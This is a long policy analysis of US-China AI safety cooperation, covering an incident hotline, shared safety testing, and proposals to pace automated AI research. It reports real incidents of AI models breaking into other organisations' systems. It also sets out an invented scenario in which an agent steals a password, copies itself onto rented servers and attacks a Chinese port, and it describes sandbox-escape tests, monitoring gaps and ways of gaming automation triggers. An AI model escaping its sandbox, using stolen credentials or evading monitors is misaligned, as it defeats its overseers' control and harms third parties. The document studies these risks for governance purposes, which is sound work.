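Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the threshold was missing the day after the White House's announcement, and it was still missing in mid-November. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even this.

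The heads of two American laboratories had asked for something similar at the UN Security Council on 23 September. As Roytburg reports, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wanted a global alert system, but as the last of three steps, after small agreements that every country could accept and ways for governments to verify each other's commitments. The US and China have started with the alerts, which makes sense for two countries because a warning is useful to the receiver even if the sender has promised nothing else.

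### A hypothetical escape

The channel is hard to design for cases where an AI agent has left its developer's systems and attacks servers in the other country. Milder incidents have already happened. OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and in June an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. If the model had got into a Chinese ministry's systems instead, nobody outside the two governments could say whether the incident would have called for a message.

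The following case is invented, and so are its times.

| Hour | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | During a test at an American laboratory, an agent uses a stolen password to rent outside servers and copies itself there |
| 6 | The copies break into a Chinese port operator's computers to get more computing power, and the port's scheduling system crashes |
| 10 | The operator tells the Chinese authorities about an attack from American-owned servers |
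| 14 | The laboratory discovers the escape |
| 20 | The laboratory tells the US government |
| 26 | The US government sends a warning to Beijing |

Chinese officials know about the attack for 16 hours before they hear from Washington. They see a skilled intrusion into a port, coming from American machines, and a cyberattack by US intelligence is an obvious explanation. For the first four hours, the laboratory does not know that anything is wrong, and it then spends six hours deciding to tell its own government. A promise by the two governments to warn each other at once could remove only the last six hours. A fast warning therefore also depends on how quickly each country's companies detect an escape and report it at home.

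The victim may also be the first to know, as it is here. Bessent has described a channel for governments to report trouble with their own models. Beijing would instead need to use it to ask whether the thing inside the port's computers was American and whether anyone in Washington was controlling it. Even "we don't know yet, we are checking" at hour 11 might delay retaliation.

The Americans would also have to decide what to put in the message. To stop the agent, the Chinese would want the addresses of the rented servers, a way to recognise copies of the agent, and the flaw in the port's software that let it in. The Americans could share the addresses with little risk. The software flaw is more awkward to share, because if American ports run the same program, Beijing would also learn how to break into them. Washington might want to warn American users first, which would delay the message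 further.

Finally, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe that an AI had escaped, since a government caught spying could always say the same. If the US government gets the hosting company to shut down the rented servers, and the attacks then stop, Beijing has some reason to think the escape was real. The shutdown ends the damage, but it isn't proof, because a government could also shut down its own spying operation.

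### Hainan and the balloon

The record of earlier hotlines between the two countries is discouraging. On 1 April 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the US plane, with 24 crew aboard, made an emergency landing at a Chinese military airfield. A direct telephone link had connected the two governments since 1998, yet American officials spent hours trying to reach someone senior in Beijing. China held the crew for 11 days, until the US government sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without clearance.

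In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart soon afterwards. Beijing refused, although the two defence ministries had had their own telephone link for 15 years. China's defence ministry later said that the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

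In both cases the equipment was there, but Beijing had a grievance and was in no hurry to talk. It would have a grievance in the port case too. One reason to expect a better result is that a warning about an escaped agent would help the receiver protect other ports. Answering in the earlier cases mainly benefited the Americans, who wanted their crew back in 2001 and calm in 2023.

The present lines also belong to different parts of government. Bessent and He are economic officials, better matched in rank than the delegations in Geneva, but the people who would first suspect an American cyberattack work in security agencies and the armed forces. According to Xinhua, the two militaries agreed in September to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If the AI channel and the military line go to different offices, someone has to make sure that a warning on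 the AI channel reaches the military officials planning a response.

### What the Cold War agreements spelled out

Washington and Moscow faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents and agreed on much more detailed written terms in September 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side whose weapon it was had to try at once to make it harmless, and either side could ask the other for information about an unexplained incident. The public description of the AI channel is looser. It covers prompt notification of "serious" incidents but mentions neither a duty to contain them nor a right to request information. Admittedly, a serious AI incident is harder to define than a nuclear explosion.

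Operators at each end of the US-Soviet hotline, set up in 1963, sent regular test messages, so both capitals knew that the line worked and that someone was there. This practice would be easy to copy and, given the Hainan incident, useful on a line to Beijing.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 went further and set rules to prevent accidents. American and Soviet warships had spent the 1960s harassing each other, and in May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required ships to keep well clear of each other, to use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side. Each side also had to give three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises, report collisions through naval attachés, and send officers to a yearly review. Serious incidents became rarer without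 either navy giving up ships.

The AI channel has no rules of conduct like these. Such rules might, for example, require laboratories to run their most dangerous tests on machines with no internet connection. They might also require cloud companies to label the traffic of AI agents, as ships signal to each other, so that the port's engineers could see at once whose agent they were dealing with. The cloud company would have to supply the label, because an escaped agent might not identify itself.

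Rules of this kind have worked less well between the United States and China. The two defence ministries agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, but the Pentagon kept complaining for years about dangerous Chinese interceptions. The Soviet and American navies both wanted to sail the open ocean without being rammed. China, however, objects to any American surveillance flights off its coast, and rules for passing safely don't resolve that objection.

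The two countries' position on escaped AI looks more like that of the two navies. Neither claims a right to release AI agents into the other's ports, but each spies on the other's computers and is unlikely to stop. If their intelligence services use AI agents for this spying, a port's operators might be unable to tell an accident from a deliberate operation. Each government would also have to accept that if it reports its accidents, the intrusions it doesn't report will look deliberate.

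## Sharing safety tests without bargaining

The incident channel is for AI systems that have already caused trouble. If the two countries also shared testing methods, a laboratory might find a fault before releasing a system, and neither government would have to accept a limit in return.

Sheehan's plan, "AI safety in parallel", is for each country to make its own laboratories safer whatever the other does. This kind of exchange is central to the plan. Talks would spread useful methods and show each government what the other was doing. Sheehan thinks this visibility matters because leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume there are none and race harder.

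The approach doesn't depend on trust. If Chinese officials say they take a danger "very seriously", the Americans don't have to take their word for it. People who have spent months running a test can answer detailed questions about it that someone reading from a brief couldn't. Sheehan wants each side to gain confidence in how well the other understands the risks, whatever it thinks of the other's intentions. Evidence of that understanding is useful, though a government can understand a risk well and still decide to take it.

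### What stays off the agenda

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, turns Sheehan's idea into a short agenda. It covers models that help with cyberattacks, models that help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models whose defective code or bad advice could wreck critical infrastructure. Specialists from government agencies would meet often and treat each danger as a technical problem.

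These proposals exclude export controls, China's policy of releasing open-weight models, and Chinese access to American models such as Mythos. Beijing would see pressure on open-weight models as a way to hold back its AI industry, and Washington encourages such models at home. Engineers could still discuss how to build safeguards that keep working after someone downloads and modifies a model, a problem neither country has solved.

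Sheehan also rejects trading American chips for Chinese safety measures, because a government that worked on safety only as a concession would do it half-heartedly. This argument is convincing for research, which takes years of effort, but less so for simple precautions, since disconnecting a test machine from the internet gives the same protection whatever the motive.

This approach leaves out export controls, the subject that China's diplomats pressed in Geneva in 2024, when the Americans had sent technical specialists. It therefore works only if Beijing wants safer AI for its own sake. Some evidence suggests that it does. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark of Anthropic said that its results resembled his company's, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026). Zheng Nanning, who briefed China's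 Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned a Shanghai conference later that year about loss of control through recursive self-improvement, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*.

### One exchange, step by step

Neither government has published a procedure for sharing tests. The exchange below is invented, including its numbers. It concerns sandboxes, the sealed computer environments in which developers run models they don't yet trust. At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan suggested sandboxes as a subject, along with models that behave differently once they recognise a test, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

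1. The two sides choose a risk: a model might leave its sandbox without anyone telling it to. They agree on what counts as leaving. Reaching the internet obviously does, but they may have to argue about reaching another machine in the same building.
2. The Americans describe their test. They give the model an ordinary programming task that is much easier to finish by using a weakness they have planted in the sandbox. They explain how many times they run it, which tools the model has, and how they check whether it has noticed the test. The Chinese then describe theirs.
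3. Each country tests its own models at home, and the two compare results. If the results are too sensitive, they compare only the thresholds at which they would hold a model back.
4. They discuss mitigations, such as a second model that watches for suspicious commands, and what each one costs in time and false alarms.
5. Six months later, each side reports what it changed and whether escapes became rarer.

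Suppose American laboratories would hold back a model that escapes in more than 1% of runs, and Chinese laboratories would hold back a model that escapes in more than 5%. If a model escapes in 3 of 100 runs, its true escape rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, so neither side can tell whether the model is over that side's limit. With 30 escapes in 1,000 runs, the range shrinks to between 2% and 4.3%, and the engineers know that an American laboratory would hold the model back and a Chinese one would release it. They could learn this without handing over a model or the planted weakness.

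The final report is still only a claim, but a Chinese team that complains about its monitor raising a false alarm in one out of five runs has probably built one.

Other subjects may be easier to start with than sandboxes. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 topics. Seven were former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six were involved in Track II or AI safety work. The former officials saw a better than even chance of productive talks on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics included weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models and misuse by non-state actors. The ranking is only suggestive, because the panel was small and Kimmel drew most of it from personal contacts. The ranking also favours biology, where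 tests are especially dangerous to share.

### When a test helps to build what it tests for

A thorough test of whether a model can help make a pathogen needs hard questions and correct answers. The questions show where an amateur would get stuck, and the answers show how to get past those points.

A test can help a developer who wants the dangerous ability, even without the answers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* points out that a score gives such a developer something to aim at. The developer can change the model, run the test again and keep whatever raises the score. Testers also look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, since a weak attempt would make the model look safer than it is. The instruction to "think step by step" greatly improved models' results on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their products.

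Singer would therefore withhold specialist biological knowledge and the prompts that get models to disclose sensitive data. The two sides could still discuss how to organise a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. They could also share the software that runs tests without sharing the dangerous questions. The United States was similarly selective in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

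Safety techniques can also make models more capable. Sheehan gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, which he thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt. He doesn't say how to measure either figure, but a rough calculation can illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose the technique cuts a Chinese laboratory's yearly chance of a serious escape from 4% to 3%. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, writes that models are doubling in capability every four months. At that rate, a 2% gain is worth about three and a half days of progress. The United States would be giving its rival that much progress in return for a one-point drop in the yearly risk of an escape that could reach American networks.

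If the percentages were reversed, the bargain would be terrible, because the risk of an escape would fall only from 4% to 3.92% and the rival would gain 39 days.

Real cases are harder to judge because nobody knows the percentages in advance. Training on human judgements makes models better behaved, but it also makes them more capable. Small gains also add up, and ten techniques worth 2% each would together be worth about five weeks. A safer model may also get more use. If the laboratory in the example ran its model a third more often because it seemed safer, and the extra runs were as risky as the rest, the expected number of escapes would return to its original level.

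### What each country could teach the other

The United States has more experience than China in testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or deliberately evading an operator's control. Its companies have disclosed instructive failures, including the escapes of summer 2026. Sheehan doesn't expect the American lead in testing to last automatically, since Chinese researchers have been inventive with much less compute.

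China has more experience requiring companies to test their AI models. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to assess the service's safety and register with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse. It must refuse no more than 5% of a set that it should answer, which prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

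Since September 2025, Chinese rules have also required labels on AI-generated content, some visible to users and some hidden in the file's data. Sheehan adds that regulators have written strict rules for companion chatbots and are developing safeguards for AI agents. He says regulation has not dramatically slowed Chinese innovation.

American regulators could not simply copy this system. Many of the test questions concern politics, and a model that answers all of them acceptably might still break out of a sandbox. The procedure is more useful than the questions, because American officials could learn from it how a regulator handles hundreds of registrations, how often it updates a standard, and how companies try to get around that standard.

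### What the unofficial talks have produced

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held 14 rounds of Track II talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The talks' most tangible products are parallel glossaries, in which each side gives its own definitions of the same terms. The Americans published theirs in August 2024 and have since added ten terms. At the Munich round in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

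Differences between definitions show why this work is needed. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American experts define loss of control as people being unable to direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. Chinese leaders' phrase "human control" may cover more. DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July suggests that the Communist Party is leaning towards a meaning that includes preserving human judgement and power in general. Two delegations could therefore agree to keep AI under human control and then work on different problems.

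Other definitions are of little use for testing. The Americans call a risk catastrophic if the event would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's people or immediately disable at least half its infrastructure or livable environment. In the United States, 20% is nearly 70 million people. A model could be capable of far less harm than that and still be much too dangerous to release.

The Brookings-Tsinghua group also agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported this shortly before the Geneva talks of May 2024, and Biden and Xi affirmed much the same principle that November. The timing is consistent with the hope that talks between experts can help governments agree, but it doesn't prove that the leaders took the idea from the experts.

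Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023, which bring together leading scientists from China and the West. At the 2024 meeting in Beijing, the scientists called for a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, as Silicon UK reported. In their statement from the April 2026 London meeting, reproduced in full in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they ask leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models for cyberattack and biological abilities. This fits safety in parallel, but the scientists also want governments and developers to agree, under a legal compact, on levels of cyber ability that would trigger tests and delay a release. The statements do not bind any government.

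### Is an exchange of methods enough?

Sheehan admits that his approach may not be enough. At the rate of progress McGuire gives, models would become almost three times as capable between meetings six months apart, so a test the engineers discussed in spring might be out of date by autumn. MacCarthy and Schonander want frequent contact between specialists, perhaps with a promise to get in touch between meetings when something urgent happens. That would help keep the tests up to date, but a laboratory could still ignore the results.

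Some critics fear that the talks would replace action. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, complained that the September summit put "ceremony over action". Kimmel, who supports talks, concedes that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing, because they can fill out a summit statement, look responsible and delay binding rules. Safety in parallel should limit the damage, since no domestic rule has to wait for the other country, but a government that didn't want to regulate could still point to the dialogue as proof that it was dealing with the problem. This is a bigger danger in the United States than in China, which already requires companies to test.

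Talks can also be used to gather intelligence, and some Americans recommend them for this reason. Jeannette Chu, a former US export control attaché in Beijing, said that talking shows Washington China's successes and failures, and asked why it would cut itself off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese official who read this might send diplomats again instead of engineers. Singer proposes settling beforehand what each side will withhold, with the American government consulting its AI companies. This protects the most valuable secrets but can't remove the problem entirely, because one purpose of the talks is to show each government what the other is doing.

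The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* raises the opposite worry, that harmless talks could gradually lead to binding limits that only the honest side would keep. It supports dialogue but argues against Washington signing any agreement.

### McGuire's case for actual limits

McGuire, who led US policy on Chinese AI in Biden's National Security Council, doubts that talks alone will change Beijing's behaviour. In his view, China worries more about falling behind than about terrorists with dangerous models, and won't accept serious constraints while it thinks it can catch up. Before the Beijing summit, he put the American lead at eight months and argued that much tighter export controls could stretch it to 18 or 24. He thinks China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both countries, and would expect the United States to catch any cheating.

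MacCarthy and Schonander criticise McGuire for treating the dialogue like an arms control negotiation, but all three want a narrow dialogue on safety that leaves out export controls. McGuire doesn't want Trump to seek an agreement yet, because he thinks nobody could verify one now. He sees the dialogue as preparation for real limits, while MacCarthy and Schonander think even shared norms are the wrong goal.

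McGuire's plan depends on the weaker country becoming more willing to accept limits as it falls further behind. In Roussel and colleagues' race model it becomes less willing, and in practice China might spend more on catching up. His plan also needs the gap to widen, and it has been narrowing. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. Scores don't translate neatly into months, but they don't suggest that the American lead is growing.

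Pressure could also end the exchange of methods. Kimmel notes that China suspended several dialogues with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. At the Shenzhen summit, however, Xi called for more communication on AI despite the new chip restrictions, which better supports McGuire's view.

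## Pacing automated AI research

Pacing would limit how fast laboratories can develop AI, which sharing tests does not do. Supporters of pacing worry most about the AI research that AI systems now do themselves.

### The loop, and what could slow it

In each round of recursive self-improvement (RSI), people or AI systems think of an improvement, write the code to test it, run experiments, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and build whatever works into the next big training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) points out that a failure at any of these steps can hold up all the others. A better model does some of the steps faster, so the next model arrives sooner and does them faster still.

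People are becoming the slow step in AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, because its model Claude wrote most of it. Anthropic thinks this figure overstates the gain in productivity, but human review of the code had already become a bottleneck. The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

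This matters for safety. Suppose, for illustration, that people spend 20% of a project's time checking results and choosing what to try next, while coding and experiments take the other 80%. If AI does the 80% ten times faster, the project runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did it instantly, the project would run only five times as fast. But if AI also takes over half of the human work at the same tenfold speed, the project runs about 5.3 times as fast. A laboratory in a race therefore has a strong reason to cut back on human checking, which is when people would notice that something had gone wrong.

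Anthropic already has Claude review proposed changes to its code, and estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Automated checking can therefore make a laboratory safer, but it leaves people seeing very little of the work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people see only the 50 or so with the highest priority.

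Several things could slow the loop. A thousand automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, and OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. Experiments also take time, and a training run that takes 87 days on the available chips will take that long whether a person or a model designed it. Research may also get harder as the easy ideas run out. In a January paper on AI in science, OpenAI (2026) cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

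The loop speeds up if research gets faster more quickly than it gets harder, and slows down if the reverse is true. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to build, and each generation makes research 50% faster. If each also takes 30% more work than the last, the next two generations take 10.4 and 9 months, and later ones keep getting shorter. If each takes 80% more work, the next two take 14.4 and 17.3 months, and the loop slows down without anyone pacing it. Anthropic says that none of the abilities it can measure has started to level off, but that doesn't show how hard the next steps will be.

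Speeding up researchers' work also speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor. In March, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take roughly ten times the gain it was seeing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts both numbers and guesses that speeding up research labour about fivefold would be enough to double the pace.

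### How much of the research AI does now

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on automated AI research, but they measure different things. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to AI agents and that would take a person two to four hours. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of these without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code for running models.

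OpenAI also said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. High-level planning was still a minimal part of its agents' work, and more than half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

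Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude leads. It rates work on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. To produce these estimates, Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents. One copy of Claude then studied how the company did each kind of task, and another rated the level of automation.

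The two percentages can't be compared. OpenAI's is the success rate on jobs its researchers chose to hand over, so it could rise simply because they learned which jobs to keep for themselves. Anthropic's depends on how it divides research into tasks and on Claude's assessment of itself.

A better estimate of the effect on progress comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, mainly through the help it gave researchers. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. These findings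 fit Redwood's guess better than Anthropic's, although the models had improved since the spring.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

On 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that internal models had broken into another company's systems, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask any company to slow down now, and they didn't specify what the tools would be or how fast is too fast. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option to pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

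*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) quotes a count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of their employees. Elon Musk's xAI was absent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the wording was far too soft for that danger.

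OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, but Anthropic expressed more urgency. OpenAI wrote that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the statement's language, Axios reported. Anthropic later called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. In June, it had said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

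The companies had disagreed about who should be in charge. In the same week of June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amodei also wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he had gone further than the statement, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and set out steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

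OpenAI is still building an automated researcher, though it says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. It says it will slow or stop work on systems it can't make safe enough.

### Five proposals for the September talks

The Center for American Progress tried to turn the employees' request into an agenda for the two governments. Its report, published before the September talks, suggested opening with a technical briefing on OpenAI's July incident and letting the Chinese side ask questions. The American side would then ask directly whether China was open to developing ways of pacing. The report proposed five deliverables.

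| Deliverable | What the Center for American Progress wanted | What the governments announced in September |
|---|---|---|
| "AI red phone" | A line for sharing urgent safety concerns in real time | An incident channel, without published details |
| Definition of a "genuine security threat" | A narrow description of dangers that would require pacing, to widen over time | No definition |
| Working group | Regular meetings of officials, scientists, companies and safety groups on how each side uses tests and restrictions to pace AI | An AI dialogue, with no public mandate to discuss pacing |
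| Declaration on research | A joint commitment to publish work on alignment and control | No declaration |
| Presidents' statement | Shared concern about loss of control, and a promise to discuss pacing | Separate lists of results, with no promise on pacing |

Beijing has called for separating genuine threats from commercial competition, so the proposed definition starts from a Chinese idea. The working group would also take up a Chinese suggestion, "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities. Washington had reportedly floated a weaker proposal to ask laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress considered this proposal inadequate after the July incidents.

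One argument for the United States publishing its alignment and control research, even if China publishes nothing, is that Chinese laboratories that used the research would be less likely to lose control of their models. This is convincing for methods that only make a model easier to control, but less convincing for methods that also make it more capable.

### What exactly would slow down

None of the five deliverables would slow anything by itself. Anthropic says a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A pause also has to specify which activity slows down.

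Limits on releases would be the easiest to check, since releases are public. But a company could stop releasing new models and still use them internally to build better ones. One of the OpenAI models involved in the July incident was a research prototype that the company never meant to release.

Limiting large training runs would address the danger more directly. It would delay the next generation of models, but laboratories could still look for better methods in small experiments, so progress could jump when the limit ended.

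Limiting companies' internal use of AI agents as researchers would act on the loop directly. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A rule could cap that ratio or reserve some decisions for people. But the same agents also do safety research. In one Anthropic experiment, agents tried to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, but a ban on AI researchers could still slow the safety work that the pause was meant to make time for. An exemption for safety research would help, if the two governments could agree on what counts as safety research. A full prohibition on superintelligence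 research would be far more drastic than any of these limits.

OpenAI's data show how easily a narrow limit can fail. On 7 August the company put extra security restrictions on a model called Astra after early signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed, which implies that total computing power for reinforcement learning fell by only about 2%.

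OpenAI intended this as a safety measure for one model, not as a way to slow its research as a whole. But a laboratory under an international limit would have the same reason to use its idle chips. If the aim is to slow the laboratory, the limit has to cover all the computing power it uses for research and training, and specify what the rest may be used for. Safety research and running existing models for customers are obvious uses.

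### Compute or automation as the trigger

A compute trigger starts the limit when a laboratory plans a training run above a set number of FLOP. An automation trigger starts it when AI does more than a set share of the research.

| | Compute trigger | Automation trigger |
|---|---|---|
| When the laboratory knows it has reached the line | Before the run starts | After someone has rated the work |
| Evidence | Chips, electricity and records of the run | Work logs, internal messages and ratings |
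| Easiest way round it | Better methods, or many smaller runs | A human sign-off that changes little |
| What it misses | Rapid research on little compute | Dangerous models that people still design |

Compute limits have the great advantage that inspectors can count physical hardware, but a fixed number of FLOP can train a better model each year. Suppose better methods halve the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability every 12 months. After two years, a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would allow a model that would have needed 4 × 10^26 at the start. If automated research made methods improve twice as fast, the ceiling would allow a model that would have needed 16 × 10^26. A compute trigger therefore becomes ineffective fastest during recursive self-improvement (RSI), unless the governments keep lowering it.

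An automation trigger directly tracks how much AI research is automated, but a laboratory could easily manipulate it. If the limit was 50% and Claude led 52% of Anthropic's work, the company could have an engineer approve each plan before Claude started. That might move enough tasks to a lower level of automation to bring the share under the limit, even though Claude would still do nearly all the intellectual work.

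Outsiders would struggle to check the figure. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey on how much the models helped gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people judge such things poorly. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. A company that withholds this evidence from its American competitors is unlikely to show it to Chinese officials. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing the models from outside is also getting harder.

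A combination looks more workable, in which the governments limit compute once AI is doing enough of the research. Suppose an American laboratory reports that AI has led more than half its research for two consecutive quarters. American evaluators, who can see the company's secrets, check the claim and find that progress has doubled and that human reviewers can't keep up. Laboratories in both countries would then have to hold the compute they use for research and training at its current level for six months. Chinese inspectors would need to check the laboratory's chips but not its internal messages.

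Even under this version, the alarm would probably go off first in the United States, so Chinese laboratories would have to slow down because of something an American company had done, based on American evaluators' judgment. Washington would never agree to a rule that slowed only the American laboratory. Beijing might accept a joint limit more readily if its own evaluators could also raise the alarm, and if the rule froze spending at the same absolute level in both countries rather than at each laboratory's current level.

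There may not be long to work this out. If Anthropic's figure kept rising by as many percentage points a month as it did between February and August, it would pass 50% in about February 2027.

### Who decides, and when it ends

Companies could act fastest. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI asked the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. But competitors that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, as one of the OpenAI signatories warned in July. An agreement among American companies also wouldn't bind Chinese ones. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thinks a pacing arrangement could begin with just the United States and China.

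If both governments had to agree that the trigger had been reached, either could block a pause by disputing the evidence. But if either could start a pause alone, it might do so just as its rival was about to pull ahead. One compromise would let either government start a short pause, perhaps 30 days, but require both to agree to extend it. That would give the evaluators time to examine the evidence, and neither side could stop the other for long.

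The same problem arises in deciding when to end the pause. The state lawmakers want the laboratories to cooperate until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities, but there is no accepted way to compare the two. A country that was behind could always say that the evidence wasn't good enough yet. A fixed end date avoids this argument, but development might restart before anyone has solved the safety problem. The governments could combine the two approaches by letting the pause expire on a set date unless both renewed it, and by agreeing beforehand on what the laboratories should be able to show by then. For example, the laboratories might have to show that their monitoring catches nearly all deliberately planted sabotage attempts.

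### Would China follow, and who would gain?

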